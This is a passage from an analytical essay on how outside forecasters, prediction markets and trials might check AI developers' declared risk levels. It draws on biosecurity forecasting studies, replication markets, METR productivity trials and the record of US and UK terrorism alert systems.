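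Nobody can check these risk figures against results soon, but the participants had also forecast when AI would reach each ability. The median respondent thought that AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity group SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 model with virologists and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

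Other tests gave similar results. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight sets of biology questions. On the text-only part of the virology test, the best score more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. If a developer had declared in spring 2025 that its model equaled top virologists on this test, it would have been right, but most of the forecasting panel would have doubted it.

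### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The second survey concerned people's performance with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks, three of them core tasks, of the kind needed for work with viruses. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

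In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table compares the median forecasts with the outcome and with the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
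|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The 12% forecast for the internet-only group was slightly off. If that had been the true success rate, there would still be about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The 27% forecast for the AI group was much further off. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people is roughly one in a million. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance is only about 0.4%.

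The trial is much less conclusive about uplift, the extra success that people have with AI. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12). Hong and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

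Which forecasters were most accurate also depends on the question. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply that AI would raise those rates by a factor of only 1.33, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of two. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a factor of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A virologist may have greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed but judged fairly well how much a chatbot would help them.

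Parry and colleagues found only small differences between the groups. On both forecasts, they compared the virologists with everyone else and the superforecasters with all the experts, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. The evidence that superforecasters did better is therefore suggestive, and it comes from a single trial.

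### What the result did to estimates of risk

The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the first study, even though o3's result on the virology test was by then public and the first panel had said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but its survey's definition of an outbreak was if anything broader. People who imagine a distant achievement may also picture a world in which AI is powerful in other ways, and so find the achievement less alarming when it comes early, without those other changes. A regulator who had planned to act on the 1.5% figure would have had to choose between the two panels' estimates.

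Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Forecasters' accuracy about the trial had little connection with their views on the larger risk. In the first round, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The most accurate forecasters were almost as divided. Estimates moved closer together in the second round, but Parry and colleagues had shown participants one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have moved toward the group rather than responded to the results.

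The forecasters also said how a larger effect would change their risk estimates. If a later trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. These answers can be used to convert a laboratory result into a level of risk, though only the laboratory result can be measured.

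### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The first panel had to predict a model's score on a written test, and AI developers were improving such scores very quickly, while the second had to predict what beginners using a model would do in a laboratory. A forecaster who knew o3's virology score had good reason to expect a large effect in the trial, but it was a mistake to assume that the model's users would have its knowledge too.

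Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI helped novices less in the laboratory than the models' test scores implied. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On one core task, the models often proposed incorrect materials, and participants who used AI asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, on the one task with enough successes to study, the people who used AI most did no better than the rest, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

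Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Like the participants without AI, the forecasters were judging an assistant that they had not used for this work.

The difficulty of the tasks was also hard to predict. Although the trial's designers had consulted experts and run a pilot, their planning assumptions were further from the results than the forecasters' medians were. They had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it turned out to be fairly easy, and two other tasks were much harder than they had thought.

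Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. If the tendency is stable, an organizer can correct for it by lowering forecasts of uplift. This correction would have increased the first panel's error, because its members had already underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test. An organizer therefore needs a separate record of forecasters' past errors for each kind of question.

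### Checking claims in published research

For more than a decade, scientists have checked other people's published findings by forecasting whether they will replicate, meaning that a new team that repeats the study will get the same result. A published finding resembles a developer's declaration in one important way, since the people who made the claim have an interest in it and outsiders must judge it from a written account.

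*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. The researchers first answered a survey and then traded in prediction markets on the same findings. They could read the original papers and the plans for the new studies. If a final price of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. The average survey answer was correct for 66%. That difference could be due to chance, but the market prices were also closer to the outcomes on average, by a statistically significant margin.

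Forecast accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. In the earliest project, which Dreber and colleagues published in 2015, the prediction market correctly predicted the replication results of 70% of 40 psychology findings, and the survey 58%. Only 37.5% of the findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 62.5% of the time, more often than the survey. Across all four projects, 49% of findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right only 51% of the time, which makes the markets' 73% accuracy more impressive.

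A simple rule based only on the original p-value would have predicted replication as well as the traders did. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that predicting replication only for findings that met this cutoff would also have been right about 73% of the time. The traders could see the p-values, so their prices may largely reflect them. A test of outside forecasters on developers' claims should include a similar comparison, for example with a rule that adds the usual improvement to the previous model's result.

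Traders were right more often when they expected a finding to fail than when they expected it to replicate. Only three of the roughly 30 findings they expected to fail replicated, while 25 of the more than 70 they expected to replicate failed. They were also too optimistic overall, since the average price was 63% and only 49% of the findings replicated. Some of the findings that failed may still be true, because two of the four projects used smaller samples than the others. If forecasters treat AI developers in the same way, a low price on a developer's claim is a good reason to investigate it, but a high price is only weak evidence that the claim is correct.

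About 65% of the markets' total improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading, and 90% came within a week. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, reports accuracy between 61% and 86% for repliCATS, a large later project in which people judge studies in structured rounds instead of trading. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used a market to help choose which studies to repeat. This resembles the proposal to use a limited number of audits on the claims that forecasters doubt most.

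The organizers had defined success before anyone traded. In three of the four projects, a finding counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. This rule avoids the harder question of whether the underlying theory is true. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* points out that scientists usually settle that question by slow consensus instead of a single event, and proposes betting on the outcome of a particular experiment. The claim "This model can significantly help a novice make a weapon" is also hard to settle with a single event, so a forecasting organizer would need to replace it with a question about the result of a particular test.

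### Company markets and official forecasts

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their employees. Ford offers the clearest comparison because it already paid experts to forecast weekly car sales. Its market covered six models over 13 weeks, giving 78 outcomes. In their 2013 draft, they report that the average squared error of the market's forecasts was 25% lower than that of the experts' forecasts. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten, so the market's advantage is likely but not certain.

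The comparison was fair in ways that a contest with an AI developer might not be. The traders and the official forecasters all worked at Ford, which opened the market only to employees with relevant expertise, in departments such as marketing and engineering. Nobody had an obvious way to change a week's sales figure to suit a forecast, and the figure arrived soon enough for traders to learn from their mistakes.

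Google's markets were closer to a check on management. Employees bet on whether the company would reach its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. One goal, hiring a senior executive for a new project, had failed for six quarters in a row, and the betting on it was pessimistic. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." He said that management had changed its plans for the post, and Google met the goal that quarter.

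Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic overall. People who worked on a project, or had a friend who did, made about 10% of the trades and were more likely to bet on success, but they earned no more than others. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters, who had wide contacts and less at stake in any one project, were less optimistic and made more money. The bias faded over time as skilled traders bet against it and weaker ones left. An AI developer's staff could run a similar market on whether outside testers will reject a risk report, which would bring in knowledge that no public market has. But Google had to leave some goals out of its markets because the information was too sensitive to share with all employees, and test results on weapons would be even more sensitive.

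### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about AI's effect even on work they have just done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI tools allowed or not allowed.

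The programmers in the study expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off than the programmers, although they had received a detailed description of the study. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The outside forecasts did not correct the programmers' mistake, because nearly everyone believed that AI would save time.

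That result came from the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR reports that programmers who returned from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

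These trials show how hard it can be to settle a forecast with an experiment. A prediction that AI would speed up these programmers was wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later, but by then the experiment could no longer measure the effect well. An organizer who had promised to pay forecasters according to the second trial would have had to use a number that METR itself considers unreliable.

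Self-reports are easier to collect, but they tend to overstate gains. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures can differ because some of the extra tasks people finish quickly are worth little. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it judged that both had overstated the gain.

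Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how much AI is speeding up progress, and staff impressions are a poor basis for judging that. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

### Moving a price on purpose

Many economists have argued that no one can manipulate a prediction market for long, because other traders profit by pushing the price back. Camerer's 1998 experiment with racetrack bets supported this view. The effect of his bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although he had canceled them before the races began.

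Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how easily traders can manipulate prices, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency. They made trades that raised the price by five percentage points in some randomly chosen markets and lowered it by five points in others, and they left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices was about ten points at the start, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the change by then.

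Each shock cost at most two dollars, because the researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency to move, and a dollar bought 100 units at the time. The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average. A second experiment, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, produced broadly similar results.

Prices recovered more in markets with more traders and activity, and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus. Traders who can see an independent estimate are less likely to take a strange price as a sign that somebody has information they lack. The size of the shock probably mattered too. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a five-point move looked plausible, while a very large one would have prompted people to bet against it.

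A small shift in the price can matter if an official rule depends on an exact number. Suppose a regulator reviews any model that traders give at least a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold, and the price would be 22% without manipulation. Someone who wants to avoid the review pushes it down to 17%. If the price recovers at the average rate in the experiment, it will be about 19% two months later, still too low to trigger a review. The organizer can make this harder by running the same question on several platforms, attracting more traders, and averaging the price over time. A panel whose members have no stake in the answer and submit their forecasts privately avoids manipulation through trading, though someone could still pressure the members.

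### Testing a declared level against a trial

The Active Site trial included Claude Opus 4 and began about a month after Anthropic released that model under ASL-3 as a precaution. The trial is one of the few randomized studies in which outsiders have measured something close to what a developer's threshold describes. Anthropic's weapons threshold, as now worded, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, and most of the trial's participants were undergraduates.

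On its own, the result suggests that the precaution was stricter than the danger from novices required. But if asked in May 2025, the 77 forecasters would probably have predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, which would have seemed to confirm Anthropic's caution. Hong and colleagues published the measurement in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

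The result does not show that Anthropic was wrong to act, either. The phrase "significantly help" has no numerical definition, and the trial could not exclude an effect as large as 2.6 times. A company that applies safeguards at a low probability of danger should expect many of them to prove unnecessary. The trial also measured an average over 77 people who had received four hours of training in using AI, whereas a threshold is meant to address the few users who could get the most from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced separate steps rather than carrying out one complete project.

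By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, around four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the original trial with newer models. The median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Among 77 people, those rates would mean about five and eight successes. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so a repeat of the same size could not show which forecast was better.

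Forecasts of partial progress would be easier to test. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since a person who fails early cannot go on, but many more people reach the early steps than finish. If forecasters had predicted how far participants would get, the study would have tested their judgment much more precisely with the same 153 people. It would also have given a developer deciding which safeguards to apply an earlier sign of uplift.

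## Official threat alerts and their record

Governments have more practice than AI developers at declaring a danger level from evidence the public cannot see. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2006) described the British method in its report on the London bombings of July 2005. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which analyzes intelligence on international terrorism, looked at known plots and current investigations, chose a level, and explained the choice in a highly classified report. A wider group of officials saw a short summary. In the United States, cabinet officials changed the level in consultation with the Homeland Security Council, which included the president.

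Officials who set a level too low take the blame when an attack comes without warning, while other people bear most of the harm from false alarms. It therefore makes sense for officials to act at a lower probability. In the earlier example, where a miss did 19 times as much harm as a needless precaution, the threshold for acting was a 5% probability. For an official who feels the full harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

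### The American color code

The White House announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The system started at yellow, and a chronology from the Department of Homeland Security shows no use of green or blue. The government raised the whole country to orange five times, for 93 days in total. Three later alerts covered single industries, and one of them included the only use of red.

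| Alert | Who it covered | Days | Reason for raising the level | Reason for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Whole country | 14 | A senior al-Qaeda operative's account of possible attacks around the September 11 anniversary | The anniversary had passed; disrupted plots |
| February 2003 | Whole country | 20 | Reports of plans to attack hotels, apartment buildings and other soft targets | The end of the Hajj period; action against the threat |
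| March–April 2003 | Whole country | 30 | The coming war with Iraq | A review of intelligence |
| May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco | Fewer warning signs; Memorial Day had passed |
| December 2003–January 2004 | Whole country | 19 | A large increase in threat reports | The holidays had passed |
| August–November 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | 101 | Unusually specific information about targets | Permanent protection was in place |
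| July–August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | The London bombings | Long-term protection was in place |
| From August 2006 | Commercial flights (red for three days on flights from Britain) | Over 1,500 | Britain's own alert; fear of copycats | Still orange in November 2010 |

On November 2, 2010, the Department of Homeland Security still listed the national threat level as yellow and the level for all flights as orange. By then, the national level had been yellow on about 97% of days since 2002, so on most days it gave people no new information.

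Four of the five nationwide alerts ended at least partly because a date had passed. That makes sense if the intelligence concerned the date, but an outsider could not tell whether the danger had gone away or had never existed. Two of the industry alerts ended because protection had improved, although terrorists may still have wanted to attack. An AI developer would cause the same confusion if it lowered a model's declared level because of stronger safeguards, when the level was supposed to describe what the model can do.

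*Color Bind*, a 2007 article by the Stanford political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, reports another explanation for the February 2003 change. An unnamed official told reporters that the administration had lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without reaching red, which would have meant closing public buildings. The level returned to orange 18 days later. Shapiro and Cohen also found that none of the alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Arrests followed the August 2004 alert, but there was no evidence that the alert had led to them.

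### Vague levels, no clear action and lost trust

The directive that created the system defined risk as combining an attack's likelihood and severity, so the same color could stand for a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophe. It did not explain what made a risk "high" rather than "severe", although an earlier government plan, from January 2001, had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each level. The American Psychological Association complained that people understand such words differently, and suggested separating likelihood from severity.

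Agencies and local officials also had no agreed response to each level. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the system's designers had expected them to spend a year working out what they would do at each color, but they had more urgent work and never finished the plans. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants did not know which agency should do what at red. During the alert of December 2003, the government told people to keep their holiday travel plans, which made some wonder why it had warned them.

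Public trust in the alerts fell over time. In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current level, but only 57% found the system useful and 9% had changed their routines. By August 2004, 40% thought the level had been raised at least partly for political reasons. One study found that President Bush's approval rating rose by almost three points on average after major terrorism warnings. This shows that a warning could help the president, but not that anyone issued one for that purpose. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, said in 2005 that his side had sometimes asked "For that?" when other officials pushed hard to raise the level.

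The department tried to tighten its standards in September 2003 by deciding to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit, although it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. The bombings were a plausible reason for caution, but the department had broken its own rule, which gave people who had relied on that rule less reason to believe the next alert.

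Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes's rule to show how trust affects behavior. Let *A* be an attack and *B* an alert. After an alert, a person's belief that an attack is coming should be

P(*A* given *B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*)

Suppose someone thinks that attacks occur in 1% of months, that the government warns of half of them, and that it issues false alarms in 5% of the other months. An alert then raises the person's estimate of the chance of an attack that month from 1% to about 9%. If the person sees several alerts pass without an attack and concludes that false alarms occur in 20% of quiet months, the next alert raises the estimate only to about 2.5%. An alert also has less effect when it covers many sites. If 1,000 sites are equally likely targets, a 9% chance of an attack means a 0.009% chance for each site, and few managers would pay for extra guards at that risk. With ten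 sites, the chance for each is 0.9%.

Local officials behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did nothing comparable in later ones. A successful alert can also damage trust, because if extra security makes terrorists give up, the public sees only that no attack happened. The government could explain that the alert worked, but Shapiro and Cohen point out that politicians have a strong incentive to say so whether or not it did.

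### The 2009 review and the replacement

A task force reviewed the Homeland Security Advisory System in the summer of 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), task force members thought the alerts had worked reasonably well for police, firefighters and other first responders, who were in constant contact with the department, but poorly for the public. The task force itself wrote of indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence".

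The task force's members split equally over whether to keep colors or other grades, but agreed that any graded system needed major reform. If the grades stayed, they wanted three instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal level. They had noticed that there was no real system for lowering the level after it went up. Some wanted it to fall automatically and others wanted set conditions for lowering it, but either way officials would have to justify keeping an alert in force. The task force also recommended targeting alerts more narrowly and explaining to the public afterward what had happened.

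In 2011 the department replaced the colors with the National Terrorism Advisory System. According to Sacramento Ready's county guide, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, each alert has an expected expiry date, and the secretary can extend or cancel the alert if the threat changes. This solved the problem of levels that never fell. However, *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis (Grossman 2015), reported that the new system had issued no alerts since its creation. It had therefore raised no false alarms, but there were also no alerts from which to judge its accuracy.

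### The British level before the London bombings

Britain had seven threat levels in 2005 and kept them from the public. JTAC had raised the national level to "severe general" in November 2003 because of a plot, which the authorities then stopped. By November 2004 it knew of no credible current plot, but it kept the level unchanged because some people under investigation were probably planning attacks. Investigators had followed up and discounted those leads by May 2005, and on May 26 JTAC lowered the level one step, to "substantial". Six weeks later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system.

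The Intelligence and Security Committee concluded that lowering the level had been "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available. JTAC had no information about this or any other current plot, and the committee thought that even "substantial" was perhaps higher than the definitions justified. The head of the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the committee about a mistaken belief that arrests in 2004 had reduced what terrorists could do.

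The committee also found that the change had probably not affected the chance of stopping the attack. Transport operators based their security measures on a separate level for their industry, which stayed at "substantial" throughout, and nobody had told them of the national change. The police said that the national change had not materially affected their work. The committee therefore questioned the value of a level that could change with little or no practical effect.

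An attack after JTAC lowered the threat level is fairly weak evidence against the lower level. By JTAC's definitions, an attack was "likely" at "severe general" and "might well be mounted" at "substantial". JTAC gave no numbers, so any calculation requires guessing what these phrases meant. Suppose they meant a 30% and a 10% chance of an attack within six weeks. An attack is then three times as probable under the higher level, so someone who had thought the two levels equally justified should now be 75% confident in the higher one. For the rarer catastrophes that AI thresholds address, a fair test can take centuries, as the calculation with yearly risks showed.

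Two weeks later, events again showed the danger of judging threat levels by one event. JTAC had raised the level to "critical", the highest, after the bombings. The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered* recounts that JTAC lowered it to "severe general" on July 21, hours before a second group tried and failed to carry out attacks. The timing was embarrassing, but the new level still meant that an attack was likely.

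JTAC's written reasoning is easier to judge than its choice of level. In its May 26 summary, JTAC stated that no group at that time both wanted to attack Britain and was able to. This was almost certainly false, and it confused knowing of no such group with there being none. JTAC also warned that an attack might come without notice, but when the summary leaked, the press mostly repeated the reassuring part.

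JTAC's knowledge depended on where the agencies had looked. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the Security Service had come across two of the bombers on the edges of other investigations but had put its limited staff on more urgent cases. The committee therefore wanted every assessment to explain how much of the threat the agencies could see. A developer that reports finding no dangerous ability should likewise describe how long its testers tried, what tools they used, and what they did not test.

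### Whether outside forecasters did better

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned the Policy Analysis Market, a public market in forecasts about the Middle East. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments, and officials would have read the prices as probabilities. In July two senators denounced the plan as a way to gamble on terrorism, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. The market never opened for real trading, so there is no evidence of how accurate its forecasts would have been. The cancellation shows that objections to a market's subject can end it before anyone can measure how well it works. A market on AI-assisted attacks would face the same objection.

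The intelligence agencies later tried a less provocative form of forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 their research agency, IARPA, funded a tournament to find "new ways to generate accurate forecasts" (Good Authority, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*). Five university and industry teams competed, and the winner, the Good Judgment Project, was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent.

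Alongside the tournament, the agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. Thousands of government employees signed up and several hundred traded regularly, using points instead of money. To test the market against the agencies' ordinary work, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 high-quality intelligence reports that various agencies wrote together between 2012 and 2014. The forecasts were expressed in words, so five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The researchers then compared these estimates with the market price on the same day.

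The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities differed from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) by an average of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. Traders had newer information, because the questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was smaller when the delay was longer, and it remained when readers updated the reports' forecasts for recent events (average error 0.394). Both methods predicted far more events than occurred. One of the 29 events that the reports seemed to give about a 30% chance happened, as did four of the 35 that traders put in the same range.

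A critic who reanalyzed the data thought that the study's results mainly reflected its five readers rather than the reports. Each reader had made a personal forecast before opening a report, and these forecasts correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with the ones the readers then inferred from the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate ones. The most accurate reader's interpretations had an average Brier score of 0.145 and the least accurate reader's 0.362, a far larger gap than the one between the market and the reports. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although each reader worked alone.

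Although the criticism weakens the case for prediction markets, it also supports stating risks as numerical probabilities. On 83 questions, at least two people had inferred a probability from the same report, and on 22 of those questions their probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Readers of an AI developer's risk report face the same difficulty in interpreting grades such as "very unlikely". The study also does not show how well outsiders can forecast, because everyone who used the market had a security clearance.

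Official analysts can also forecast well when their accuracy is measured. Researchers who checked Canadian strategic intelligence forecasts, most of which covered less than six months, found that the stated probabilities were close to how often the events happened, though somewhat too cautious. Good Judgment's researchers reported that their best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' scores. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that American agencies do not systematically measure their own accuracy, and argue that they could and should.

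### The claim about secret information

The best-known claim from this period is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The journalist David Ignatius reported a version of it in *The Washington Post* in November 2013, citing someone involved in the project. *The Washington Times* (2014) repeated it, using the example of a pharmacist who looked things up on Google. If the claim were true, it would answer the main objection to outside forecasts of AI risk levels, which is that the developer has the best evidence.

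The study usually cited for this claim, by the IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, did not test it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the figure to a comparison between the classified market and the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which drew on both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, which grew out of the project and sells forecasts, later confirmed this and admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. The method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions, but the company has no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so the article's figure may have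 come from somewhere else.

The way Good Judgment combined the answers accounts for much of the gap. It averaged people's latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological traits, and then pushed the average toward 0% or 100%. According to technicalities and colleagues, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own market, and a plain average of the forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts' market. The study's researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although they said several others came within 2% of it.

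Pushing forecasts toward the extremes helps when many people each hold only part of the evidence and so are too cautious, but it could be dangerous for rare disasters. If an organizer doubles the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), an average forecast of 70% becomes about 84%, while a forecast of 5% becomes about 0.3%. A regulator who took this method from a geopolitical tournament might make a serious warning about an AI model look like a negligible risk.

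The comparison is still somewhat encouraging for outsiders, because people without clearances forecast about as well as people with them when both groups used markets. But the analysts were not necessarily experts on the questions they chose. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on intelligence forecasting, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the ruble. The commenter added that classified markets have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable, and cited research showing that people give secret information too much weight simply because it is secret. Outsiders can also follow most geopolitical events in newspapers, but they can't find a developer's unpublished test results there.

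Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the intelligence agencies made "negligible use" of their forecasting platforms in reports, despite the platforms' greater accuracy. A check on AI developers would need someone whose job includes responding to the forecasts.

### How far the comparison with AI extends

Volcanologists also publish alert levels, and these are much easier to score. Shapiro and Cohen point out that natural hazards do not react to warnings, that the evidence for them is usually public, and that people can see whether the event arrives. An eruption has a date and a size, so anyone can look up the alert level before it and count the misses. False alarms are harder to count, since a volcano that was close to erupting may settle down by itself. But a restless volcano shows the same signs whatever the observatory declares, while terrorists who hear an alert may wait or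 choose another target.

An AI model's abilities are like a volcano in that announcing a level does not change them. Unlike a volcano, though, the same model can be run again by testers. The harm that a threshold is meant to prevent is more like terrorism, because it is rare and the people who might cause it can adapt to the safeguards. Secrecy is a problem with both developers' test results and JTAC's intelligence.

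AI developers link each risk level to safeguards, which avoids one mistake of the American alert system. France's Vigipirate levels similarly refer to security plans and require particular measures, such as extra checks at government buildings. A developer's thresholds can still be vague, as the phrase "significantly help" shows, but its staff should at least know what to do once it has declared a level.

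Expiry dates would need adapting for AI, because a terrorist threat can pass with an anniversary, but a model keeps its abilities as long as its weights stay the same. A declared level that never falls is therefore not suspicious in itself. If a developer activates a higher level as a precaution, however, new tests could show that it was unnecessary. The developer could set a date by which it must publish new evidence and either confirm the higher level or lower it. If it misses that date, the safeguards should remain, since the delay does not make the model any safer.

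Governments and AI developers also have different reasons to get the level wrong. The officials who raised the American alerts passed most of the cost to cities and businesses, and failing to warn of an attack would have ruined their reputations, so outsiders had good reason to suspect them of warning too often. A developer that declares a higher level pays for the safeguards itself and may have to delay a product. Governments can have improper motives too, as the suspicions about election-year alerts show, but JTAC had no commercial reason to lower the British level in May 2005.

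## Credit ratings, banks' own risk estimates and outside challengers

Companies that borrow money have a commercial interest in appearing safe, as AI developers do, and most of them pay for their own credit ratings. Banks also calculate some of their own risks for regulators. Outsiders have tried for decades to correct both the ratings and the banks' estimates, and researchers have measured how well the outsiders did.

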